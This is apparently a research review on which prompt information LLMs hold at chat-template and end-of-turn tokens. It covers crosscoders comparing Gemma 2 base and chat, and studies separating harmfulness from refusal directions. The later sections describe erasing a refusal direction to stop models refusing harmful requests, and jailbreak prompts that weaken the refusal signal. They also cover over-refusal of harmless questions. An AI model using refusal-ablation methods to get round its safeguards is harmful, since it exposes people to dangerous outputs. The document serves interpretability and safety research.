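*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single token's activation holds the upcoming words in GPT-J, a base model with 28 layers. For example, the team took the activation at the last token of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and inserted it, at the same layer, at the last token of a generic prompt such as "Tell me something about". If the activation held the upcoming words, the model should continue with "New York City". The team also trained artificial prompts of ten vectors each to draw out information that ordinary prompts might miss.

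With the trained prompts, the transplant predicted the second word ahead with just over 48 per cent accuracy at the best layer, compared with 20.1 per cent for guessing it from the word before it. Accuracy for this word was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next word was highest in the last layer. The activations therefore seem to hold some information about later words separately from the next-word prediction.

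This is easier than it sounds because the test supplies the correct words in between. For example, when the model has to predict "York", "New" is already in the text. The 20.1 per cent baseline allows for this by using counts of word pairs, but GPT-J could probably beat that baseline from "New" alone, without any transplanted activation.

Pal and colleagues measured information about the next few words, not a summary of the earlier text. Activations taken from punctuation were not clearly better for predicting those words. In layer 14, the trained prompt predicted the second word ahead correctly for 47.8 per cent of activations taken from punctuation and 51.9 per cent of those taken from lower-case words that followed a space.

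#### The double line break

In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (2024), Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues tried to transplant the content of an entire paragraph. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, with a double line break between the two paragraphs. They don't say whether they used the base or chat version, though instructions of this kind suggest the chat version. They used 1,000 texts, 50 for each of 20 topic pairs.

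The researchers copied the activations at the double line break, in every layer, into a prompt that contained nothing except a double line break. They then let the model write, and compared the result with the original second paragraph. To do this, they used a separate model to turn each paragraph into a vector representing its meaning, and calculated the cosine distance between the two vectors:

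$$
d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}
$$

A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a distance near 1 means the paragraphs have little in common.

Copying the final layer also copies the prediction of the first word, so the baselines included prompts with the first one or two words of the original paragraph added after the double line break.

| What the model received | Mean distance from the original paragraph |
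|---|---|
| An empty double line break | 0.973 |
| The same, plus the first word of the original | 0.616 |
| The same, plus the first two words of the original | 0.303 |
| The transplanted double line break | 0.214 |

The transplant reduced the distance more than two words of the original text did, so it probably carried more than the opening of the paragraph. But the two words alone achieved 88 per cent of the transplant's reduction, so the advantage is small. Pochinkov and colleagues report that the difference is highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats the 1,000 texts as independent. Texts about the same pair of topics are likely to be similar, which makes the result less certain than it would be if they were independent. It would also help to know the distance between two ordinary paragraphs on the same topic, since even a perfect transfer of the topic wouldn't reproduce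 the original wording.

A few informal tests with more complex topics suggest what the activation contains. When the topic was "alternative energy storage", the model wrote about alternative energy sources but not storage. When it was recent findings in astrophysics, the model wrote about recent advances in artificial intelligence. A test on renewable energy was more successful. Two of three attempts began with a general disclaimer before turning to "Renewable energy sources". The topic must have come from the transplanted activation, because nothing in the disclaimer indicated it.

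Pochinkov and colleagues describe their results as evidence of planning, and they did measure the content of text that the model had yet to write. But the instruction had already named the second topic, so the double line break could have held a summary of the instruction, which the model then used to work out the paragraph as it wrote. The transplant also shows only that the model can use this information when it has no other context. In the original text, it could still attend to the instruction.

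A prompt that leaves a choice open would help distinguish a plan from a summary. Suppose the instruction asks for a paragraph about any animal, and the model writes about otters in one run and owls in another. If the transplant from each run reliably produced that run's animal, the double line break would have to contain information that the instruction didn't.

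## Swapping template-token activations between Gemma 2's base and chat models

In the couplet and paragraph experiments, researchers moved activations between prompts within one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues kept the prompt the same and moved activations between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). This bears on the origin claim, that fine-tuning created or strengthened storage at the end-of-turn token. They first looked for concepts that only the chat model represents and found that many appear mainly at template tokens. They then tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on its activations at those tokens.

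### One dictionary for two models

To find what fine-tuning had changed, the team trained a crosscoder, a tool that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. This is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes their activations at the same token of the same text and describes both with one shared list of "latents". Each latent stands for a possible concept. It has a single strength at each token but a separate direction in each model:

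$$
\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad
\tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}
$$

Here *x* is the text up to and including the current token, and *f* is the strength of latent *j*, which is zero for most latents at most tokens. The vectors *d* are the latent's two directions, and *b* is a constant offset for each model. Training adjusts *f*, *d* and *b* so that the two sums come close to the real activations.

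If a latent's base direction has a length of zero, the latent contributes nothing to the description of the base model. The crosscoder then treats the concept as "chat-only". The researchers measured this by comparing the two lengths:

$$
\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)
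$$

A value of 0.5 means the directions are equally long, and a value of 1 means the base direction has zero length. The team called a latent chat-only if its value was at least 0.9, and shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6.

They used activations from layer 13 of the models' 26, on a mixture of web text and chat conversations. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active at a typical token. The version they used for their main findings explained about 88 per cent of the variance in the activations.

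### Why the original crosscoder finds too many chat-only latents

A crosscoder needs some pressure to use few latents at a time, since otherwise it could describe every activation with a jumble of thousands. The original version applies an L1 penalty, which charges each latent for its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions:

$$
\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)
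$$

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this produces false chat-only latents. In "complete shrinkage", a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. A short base direction would improve the description slightly, but the penalty can outweigh that benefit and push the direction's length to zero. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but in the part that the crosscoder fails to describe.

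In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents, one for each model. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and a strength of 3. The sparsity penalty for a single shared latent is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate latents have the same total penalty, 3 × (0 + 1) for the chat model plus 3 × (1 + 0) for the base model. Since the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, one concept can appear as both a chat-only and a base-only latent.

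BatchTopK limits the number of latents without penalising length. It ranks latents by strength times combined length and keeps only the highest-ranked ones across a batch of texts, up to an average of 100 per token. Short directions are no longer penalised in themselves, so there is less pressure for them to shrink to zero. Splitting a shared concept now uses two of the limited places instead of one, which favours a single shared latent.

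To check whether this worked, the team measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent described the base model. They took the latent's chat direction and found the multiplier β that best fitted it to the base activations:

$$
\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2
$$

They calculated the same multiplier for the chat model and divided the base model's multiplier by it. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculated this ratio separately for what the crosscoder described and what it missed, and could then tell which of the two errors had occurred.

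The L1 crosscoder yielded 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which showed at least one of the two errors. The BatchTopK crosscoder yielded only 134, with little sign of either error. The team found that the L1 crosscoder had the same weakness on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Any claim about what chat fine-tuning adds therefore depends heavily on the method, and the findings about template tokens below concern only the 134 BatchTopK latents.

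### Where the chat-only latents are active

Forty per cent of these latents (about 54) had most of their activity on template tokens, and 67 per cent (about 90) had at least a third of it there. This is much more than an even spread would produce, because template tokens make up a small part of a typical conversation and don't appear in ordinary web text. The corresponding figures for shared latents would still be useful, because any latent that responds to chat conversations has some chance of being active on their template tokens.

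The researchers interpreted individual latents by reading texts that activated them, forming a hypothesis and testing it on their own prompts. Many latents described the user's message.

| What activates the latent | Share of its activity on template tokens |
|---|---|
| A request for detailed information | 93% |
| A joke | 68% |
| A request to rewrite or paraphrase something | 59% |
| A request for a summary | 50% |
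| A false statement by the user (first latent) | 48% |
| The length of reply requested | 40% |
| A question that needs information the model lacks | 39% |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27% |
| A false statement by the user (second latent) | 16% |

The latent for detailed information is the clearest example. Its peak activation was 82 for "Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake" and 81 when "lengthy" replaced "detailed". It fell to 20 for a "super short" recipe and to 0 for a "one sentence" recipe. All four prompts ask about the same dish, so the latent responds to how much information the user asks for. It is active almost entirely on template tokens, and its ratio for the part of the base model that the crosscoder described was 0.08. This makes it a good candidate for prompt information that the model learned to represent at these tokens during fine-tuning.

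Other latents distinguish prompts in ways that keyword matching would not. One had an activation of 52 for "What is the current Gold price?" but 0 for "What determines the current Gold price?", which doesn't require up-to-date information. Another responded to "How to build a bomb?" but not to a hostile remark about French people, which activated a separate latent for stereotypes.

These examples support the presence claim for template tokens as a group, but the percentages pool all the markers, so the end-of-turn token might account for most of a latent's activity or very little of it. The group also includes markers that follow the model's own messages. One latent with 97 per cent of its activity on template tokens responds to the model having refused a request, so it describes a reply and not a prompt. Each latent is also a label of the kind discussed earlier, such as "wants detail" or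 "contains a joke". Such a label could indicate that a user wants a detailed recipe, but not that the recipe is for apple cake.

The evidence about origin also varies between latents. The latent for questions about the model's feelings and experiences had a ratio of 0.43, so something similar seems to exist in the base model. Even when the ratio is near zero, the base model could represent the same property in an unrelated direction or in a layer other than 13, and a probe might still find it. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, suggest that applying their ratio test to sparse autoencoders might work even better than a crosscoder.

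#### Steering with two of the latents

The team also tested whether some of these latents affect what the model writes. They gave the chat model the prompt "How do I make cheese?" and added a latent's chat direction to the activations of the input, but not the reply. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model said that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions among other things. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times its highest recorded activation, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to discuss cheese-making.

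The difference between the two refusals suggests that later tokens use what the latent represents, not only a general signal to refuse. But the steering covered the user's words as well as the markers, so the model could have taken the information from either. The second result is also weaker than the first because it required such strong steering.

### The swap

The causal test of the template tokens uses whole activations instead of individual latents. It has three steps:

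1. The researchers run the base and chat models on the same conversation and save the activations of both after layer 13.
2. They build a hybrid set with the chat model's activations at every template token and the base model's everywhere else, including at the words of the reply.
3. They pass the hybrid through the chat model's remaining layers and compare its next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model.

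The test used 512 conversations, with requests from an existing dataset and replies that the chat model wrote. The KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's averaged 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over reply tokens 2 to 10. For scale, a 50-50 split between two words diverges from a 90-10 split by 0.51.

The researchers left out the first reply token because the hybrid's prediction for it would nearly match the chat model's. Both models predict that token at the last prompt token, where the hybrid has the chat model's own activation. The predictions would still differ slightly because the remaining layers at that position can attend to base activations from the user's words. The hybrid predicts each later reply token at the reply token before it, where it starts from a base activation.

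#### How much of the gap the swap closes

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the divergence that remains when every activation comes from the base model. Minder and colleagues show this baseline only in a chart, but other results in the paper indicate its approximate size. In one comparison, they ranked 3,176 latents by how specific each was to the chat model, then added either the upper or the lower half to the base activations at every token.

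| Change to the base activations | Reduction in divergence, reply tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Lower half of the ranked latents added at every token | 6% |
| Chat activations used at template tokens only | About 50% (estimated) |
| Upper half of the ranked latents added at every token | 50% |
| Chat version of all latents used at every token | 78% |

The paper describes the template swap as equal to or slightly better than the upper half of the latents. If 0.507 is about half of the baseline, the baseline is about 1.0. The paper reports that the gap between the base and chat models is more than three times as large over tokens 2 to 10 as over full replies, so the full-reply baseline would be below about 0.34. By these estimates, the swap closes about half of the gap near the start of a reply and perhaps a third or less over the full reply.

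The swap removed a larger share of the early gap than of the overall gap, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the estimates. The early gap is more than three times the overall gap without the swap, but only about twice as large with it (0.507 versus 0.239). The markers seem to have the most influence on how a reply opens. Later in the reply, the hybrid can also pick up the chat model's style from the words it has already been given, so the markers add less.

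The swap is good evidence that the model uses something stored at the template tokens. The hybrid differs from the baseline only in the activations at those tokens, and predictions from the second reply token onwards come from other positions. Those predictions can improve only if the layers after the swap use the template-token activations, either directly or through other tokens. The test misses any information that reply tokens had already received from the template tokens in earlier layers.

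### What the model reads there

Minder and colleagues conclude that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated in the template tokens, and they connect this with work by Leong and colleagues (2025) on refusal. The swap supports their conclusion but doesn't show that these tokens hold a summary of the prompt. It measures where the two models differ in ways that affect the output, and the models can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with a particular message.

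Fine-tuning might add the same signal to the markers in every conversation, such as "the assistant is about to speak" or "open with a friendly sentence". Base activations at the markers would lack this signal, so the hybrid would sound less like a chat model. Restoring the signal would lower the divergence for both a question about volcanoes and a request for a poem, even if the signal was identical in both. Some of the effect could even come from the header before the user's message, which can at least mark the text as a conversation.

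The paper also cites Tigges and colleagues and Pochinkov and colleagues as evidence that template tokens encode summaries, but neither study tested template tokens.

#### A base model in an unfamiliar format

Another possibility is that the base model doesn't handle the markers properly. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier crosscoder for the same two models, reports that Gemma's official template "often breaks the base model" and uses the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" instead.

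If the base model produces abnormal activations at the markers, passing them to the chat model's later layers could disrupt its predictions. Replacing them with chat activations would then reduce the divergence even if the chat activations contained nothing about the prompt. Similarly, a latent could appear at the markers only in the chat model because the base model has never learnt what the markers are for. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template is one reason the earlier crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents (265 out of 16,384), although that crosscoder was also much smaller.

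The base model's unfamiliarity with the chat format could easily account for a large part of the drop in divergence, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A latent that distinguishes a detailed recipe from a one-sentence recipe requires information about the request, which familiarity with the format wouldn't supply. For the Llama models, the team replaced several markers with ordinary tokens, such as a row of hash signs, because the input vectors for the original markers were very different between the base and chat models. Repeating the swap on a plain-text version of the conversations would show how much of the effect remains.

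#### What a swap between models can miss

The test can also understate what the markers store. Suppose both models record the prompt's topic at the end-of-turn token in the same way. The later layers would already get the topic from the base activations, so swapping in the chat activations would change nothing, even though the topic was stored and in use. The swap would reveal only what the chat model had added. Work on full stops and rhymes has already found this kind of storage in base models. The gap that remains after the swap is therefore not evidence against a summary, and it may come from base activations at the words of the reply as well as those of the prompt.

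The opposite swap would help test whether the chat model depends on what fine-tuning added to the markers by layer 13. It would replace the chat model's activations at the markers with the base model's and keep the chat model's own activations everywhere else. If the chat model's replies hardly changed, it could do without what fine-tuning added.

Finally, the researchers swapped all the template tokens at once, so this test can't separate the effect of the end-of-turn token from that of the four markers after it. Dumas and colleagues nevertheless name the end-of-turn token as an example of the markers that chat fine-tuning made important. The last prompt token is a particular concern because its activation already contains a good deal of information about how the reply will begin. Leaving out the first reply token removes the last prompt token's direct effect on that word, but later reply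 tokens can still attend to the last prompt token, which could help with the second and third words.

### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that an activation can contain a lot of information that isn't about the prompt. It examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as giving risky financial advice or believing false facts about baking. The researchers started from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

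The method is simple. The researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the training subject. They took the difference between the two activations in the middle layer, at each of the first five tokens, and averaged it over the samples:

$$
\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)
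$$

To interpret this average difference, the researchers inserted it into a prompt made of repeated tokens and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For a Qwen 2.5 model trained on risky financial advice, the most likely tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered the same model with the average difference on an unrelated request, it wrote "High-growth stocks help you earn big." An automated investigator based on GPT-5 was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning when it had these results as when it could only question the models.

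The trace describes the model's training data and is present whatever text the model reads. None of this information came from the samples, which weren't about finance. The first few tokens of a sample can attend to almost nothing, and averaging over 10,000 samples removes most of what was particular to any one of them.

The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting to something all the training examples share. When they removed the traces, the models got worse at predicting their training data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces, but sometimes made the models worse at learning what they were meant to learn. They therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, including chat models.

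So the study doesn't show that chat fine-tuning leaves a trace of the same kind or size. I think it makes a constant signal at the markers more plausible, though. Chat training data covers every subject, so there is no equivalent of "stocks" for the model to overfit to. But almost every example shares the conversation format and the role of a helpful assistant, and the markers are where that format is visible. The difference between the two models at a marker can then have two parts:

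$$
h^{\text{chat}}(x)-h^{\text{base}}(x)=\bar\delta+r(x)
$$

The first part is the average over all prompts, and the second is what remains for prompt *x*. Only the second could contain a summary that fine-tuning added. The swap in Gemma 2 restores both parts together, so we can't tell from the figures 0.239 and 0.507 how much each contributes.

### The missing control

Separating the two parts requires template activations from a different prompt. The researchers would build the same hybrid for a conversation about volcanoes, but take the chat activations at its markers from a conversation about another topic, such as cooking. The swapped activations would still reflect whatever the chat model does at the markers in every conversation, but would carry no information about volcanoes. A related control would use the average chat activation at each marker over many prompts. The results below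 are invented. They cover reply tokens 2 to 10 and assume a baseline of 1.0.

| Source of the activations at the markers | Divergence if the effect is the same for every prompt | Divergence if the effect is specific to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, same prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chat model, same prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chat model, average over many prompts | 0.5 | About 1.0 |
| Chat model, a different prompt | 0.5 | 1.0 or more |

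The last two rows can differ because activations from another prompt may contradict the user's words. For example, activations from a cooking prompt could make the predictions for a volcano question worse than base activations would. The average avoids most of that conflict, so it is better for separating the shared part of the effect from the part that depends on the prompt. If the average gave a divergence of 0.6, then 0.4 of the total reduction of 0.5 would come from the signal that all conversations share, and the remaining 0.1, or 20 per cent, would depend on the prompt.

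The same approach could test the end-of-turn token on its own. Researchers would first set all the markers to their average chat activations, then restore the prompt's own activation at the end-of-turn token only. The averages would already supply the format and the assistant's role, so any further fall in the divergence would have to come from information about that prompt at that token. Restoring the other markers one at a time would show whether the end-of-turn token lowers the divergence more than they do.

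The apple-cake prompts suggest a more specific test that needs only the chat model. Researchers could patch the end-of-turn token's activations from the request for a detailed recipe into the request for a one-sentence recipe, fix the first words of the reply, and measure the reply's length. A much longer recipe would show that later tokens get the requested level of detail from the end-of-turn token. Researchers could then repeat the test on the base model to see whether fine-tuning was responsible.

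## Harmfulness at the end of the user's words, refusal at the last prompt token

The activation at a marker can depend on the prompt without summarising it. When a model is about to refuse a dangerous request, some activation before the reply has to encode that decision. That activation will differ between dangerous and ordinary requests, and swapping it will change the reply, so it can pass the tests for presence and use. But it doesn't have to encode what the user asked for, or even that the request was harmful.

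Refusal is a good case for separating a model's judgement about the prompt from its decision about the reply, because the two do not always match. Chat models accept some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They calculated it as the difference between the average activations for a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, much as Tigges and colleagues had done for sentiment. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the models refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

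They measured the activations at the template tokens after the instruction, and kept the layer and position that worked best. That position varies between models. When *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used the same selection method on Llama 3.1 8B, the best position was the last prompt token in the chat model, the second-last token in a version with only the first stage of fine-tuning, and the fourth-last in the base model. In Gemma 2 9B, it was the last token in both the base and chat versions.

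Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Researchers often assumed that it represented harmfulness.

### Sorting requests at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing the last content token with the last prompt token. They used the chat models Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Both positions can attend to the user's whole message. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the end-of-turn token and the reply's header lie between them. Llama 2's format has no separate end-of-turn token, and the reply begins after a closing instruction tag.

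At each position, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

$$
s(h)=\cos\left(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\right)-\cos\left(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)
$$

Here *h* is the activation of the request being scored, and each μ is one of the two averages. A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful requests. For example, hypothetical cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.65 would give a score of 0.15.

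When the model handles requests correctly, it refuses the harmful ones and accepts the harmless ones, so these requests can't show whether the activations track harmfulness or refusal. The two can be told apart only on requests that the model gets wrong, either harmful ones it accepts or harmless ones it refuses.

| Request | Model's response | Score if the activation tracks harmfulness | Score if the activation tracks refusal |
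|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Positive | Positive |
| Harmless | Accepts | Negative | Negative |
| Harmful | Accepts | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless | Refuses | Negative | Positive |

The harmless requests that a model refused came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions with alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer the finance question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

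At the last content token, the average scores followed harmfulness in all three models. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last prompt token, both results reversed, so the scores followed refusal. The reversal appeared from early layers on in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

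The result at the last prompt token is partly inevitable, because by the final layer the activation there must distinguish "Sorry" from "Sure" as the first word. This doesn't explain why the pattern appears in the early layers of two of the models, which suggests that they compute whether to refuse well before the final layer.

#### How clean the separation is

Individual requests vary a good deal around these averages. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that classifies a request by its score at the last content token, averaged over all layers. Its accuracy on the two kinds of mistake shows how often requests follow the pattern.

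| Model | Harmless requests it refused: classed as harmless | Harmful requests it accepted: classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The separation is almost perfect in Llama 2. In the two newer models, the detector identified only a little over half of the harmful requests that the model had accepted. The model may not have represented the others as harmful, which would be consistent with accepting them. Another possibility is that a single average captures only some kinds of harm. On an outside dataset, the Qwen2 detector caught 39.5 per cent of hateful texts, and 91.9 per cent after the researchers added some hateful examples to the harmful average.

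Zhao and colleagues may not have tested the two positions in the same way. They looked for accepted harmful requests separately for each position. For the last content token, they seem to have counted requests that the model accepted when no markers followed. These were easy to find in the two collections that also supplied the refused harmful requests, but for the last prompt token they had to use a third collection. Some accepted requests might therefore resemble the refused ones at the last content token because their style is similar.

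The instruction's last token is another possible cause. XSTest's questions end in question marks, while many of the harmful requests are commands. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the last token accounted for its readings along a harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

#### The positions in between

Zhao and colleagues repeated the scoring at every position from two tokens before the last content token to the last prompt token, averaging over layers 9 to 20. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, this range includes the end-of-turn token. The scores sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models only at the last content token.

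This is one of the few direct results about the end-of-turn token. It counts against the idea that the model gathers its judgement of the prompt there, but it doesn't show that the judgement is absent. The score depends on the overall similarity between activations, so a large difference related to refusal could hide a smaller one related to harmfulness. A probe trained on the mistakes might find the smaller difference.

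### What happens without the markers

The researchers first looked at these positions because of a simpler experiment, in which they deleted all the template tokens after the user's words. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection.

| Model | With the markers | Without the markers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 14.7 points |
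| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 37.1 points |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 16.7 points |

Because attention is causal, deleting later tokens can't change the activation at the last content token. Any judgement encoded there is therefore the same with or without the markers, yet the model refuses less often without them. Zhao and colleagues infer that models may not form the refusal signal until they process the markers.

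A more ordinary explanation is that deleting the markers makes the format unfamiliar, so the model may continue the user's text instead of answering. The researchers counted a refusal only when the output contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have counted a continuation, or nonsense, as acceptance. The two Llama 2 outputs they print are real attempts to do what the user asked, but two examples don't show how common continuations and nonsense were.

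I think the refusals that remain are more informative than those that disappear. Every model still refused most of the requests, even in an unfamiliar format. Without the markers, the last content token becomes the last prompt token, and the model has to predict the first word of its reply from there. All three models can evidently compute whether to refuse at that position. This suggests that the computation happens wherever the reply begins, and that it normally happens at the markers because they come just before the reply.

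Deletion also removes the end-of-turn token and the reply header together, so the drops in the table can't be attributed to either one alone. The averaging control proposed for the Gemma 2 swap would keep the format intact and could test each separately.

### Two directions that both produce refusals

To test whether the model uses the two kinds of information, Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction at each position:

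$$
v_{\text{harm}}=\mu^{\text{content}}_{\text{harmful}}-\mu^{\text{content}}_{\text{harmless}},\qquad
v_{\text{refuse}}=\mu^{\text{last}}_{\text{refused}}-\mu^{\text{last}}_{\text{accepted}}
$$

The superscripts give the position, either the last content token or the last prompt token. The model refused most of the harmful requests used to compute the first direction, and these came from the same collections as the refused requests used to compute the second. The two directions therefore differ mainly in where the researchers measured them, and the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" need support from other experiments.

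The researchers added each direction to the activations of harmless requests, one layer at a time. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94 per cent of the requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. We would expect this difference if harmfulness is a reason to refuse but not always a sufficient one.

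The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the activations of new requests had an average similarity to the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it accepted. The low similarity shows that the directions aren't interchangeable. But steering the model with either direction on ordinary requests leads to refusals, so this test can't show what each one represents.

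### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model that sees more harm should sound less like one that is refusing. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take a harmless request and rewrite it as "User wants to", followed by the request.
2. They add a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
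3. Without steering, the model should answer "No".
4. They add the harmfulness direction, then in a separate run the refusal direction, and count how often the answer changes.

On an ordinary request, both directions produce a refusal. Here they should produce opposite answers.

| What the added direction represents | Ordinary harmless request | Harmless request followed by the question |
|---|---|---|
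| "This request is harmful" | Refusal | "Certainly" |
| "Open with words of refusal" | Refusal | "No" |

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, where the correct answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", as if the request were harmless. Subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question.

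The size of the effect depended on the kind of harm. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting the harmfulness direction for that category at the best layer made Qwen2 answer "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did so in 32 per cent of cases, and an average over all categories in 52 per cent. The last content token therefore seems to hold more specific information than a single label for harm.

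#### Problems with the comparison

An answer that stays at "No" is weak evidence on its own, because a direction with no effect would give the same result. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so the direction could influence the answer. But "Certainly" was wrong, because the requests were still harmless. The direction seems to control whether a reply opens negatively rather than represent a judgement of the request.

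A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it, so the refusal direction hadn't produced a real refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction usually does, and that it may work by directly eliciting words of refusal. They agreed that it's an open question whether models also represent the general idea of declining. The objection affects what the direction should be called but not the main result, because only the harmfulness direction made the model answer as though a harmless request were harmful.

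The researchers also steered different tokens in the two conditions. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. Adding the refusal direction to the same tokens had almost no effect, so they added it to every input token, including the markers. The difference between the answers could therefore come partly from which tokens they steered. The refusal direction's weak effect on the earlier tokens does fit the idea, though, that the model decides whether to refuse at later positions, after reading the request.

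In a further experiment, the researchers always steered the same tokens before the question but took the direction from different positions. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last content token changed the most answers, more than the one from the end-of-turn token. However, they added each direction at its natural length, and a longer direction changes the activations more. Scaling them all to the same length would make the comparison fairer.

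That control mattered in a later test. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the reply-inversion task on newer models, and the harmfulness direction changed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. When he steered Llama at a matched strength and compared the harmfulness direction with random ones, it changed no answers, and its slight effect was towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate judgement of harm is therefore stronger for the Qwen models than for Llama.

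### How separate the two directions are

The distance between the directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated the directions at the same two positions in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated clearly only in late layers, from about layer 20 to layer 28. They report the same general structure in five model families.

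Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3 most successfully at layers 9 and 11, close to where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions most similar in its successor. At that depth, the two directions may affect the model in much the same way, which would explain why both produced refusals so reliably. The reply-inversion results would then depend on a fairly small difference between the directions.

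Other evidence favours a sharper division. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. This isn't quite the same comparison, because it uses the difference between refusing and complying instead of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at a marker.

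Zhao et al. and Chua et al. both report that some prompts that get past a model's refusals appear to weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place.

The harmfulness judgement must still reach the refusal decision. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by patching attention-head outputs between matched pairs of requests, at a marker near the start of the reply, and measuring the change along the refusal direction. Patching only the harmfulness direction reproduced 33 per cent of the full effect in OLMo-3 7B, 38 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and 59 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. So harmfulness influences the decision, but in OLMo and Qwen most of the effect comes from something else. The OLMo figure comes from 42 pairs and the Qwen figure from only 19.

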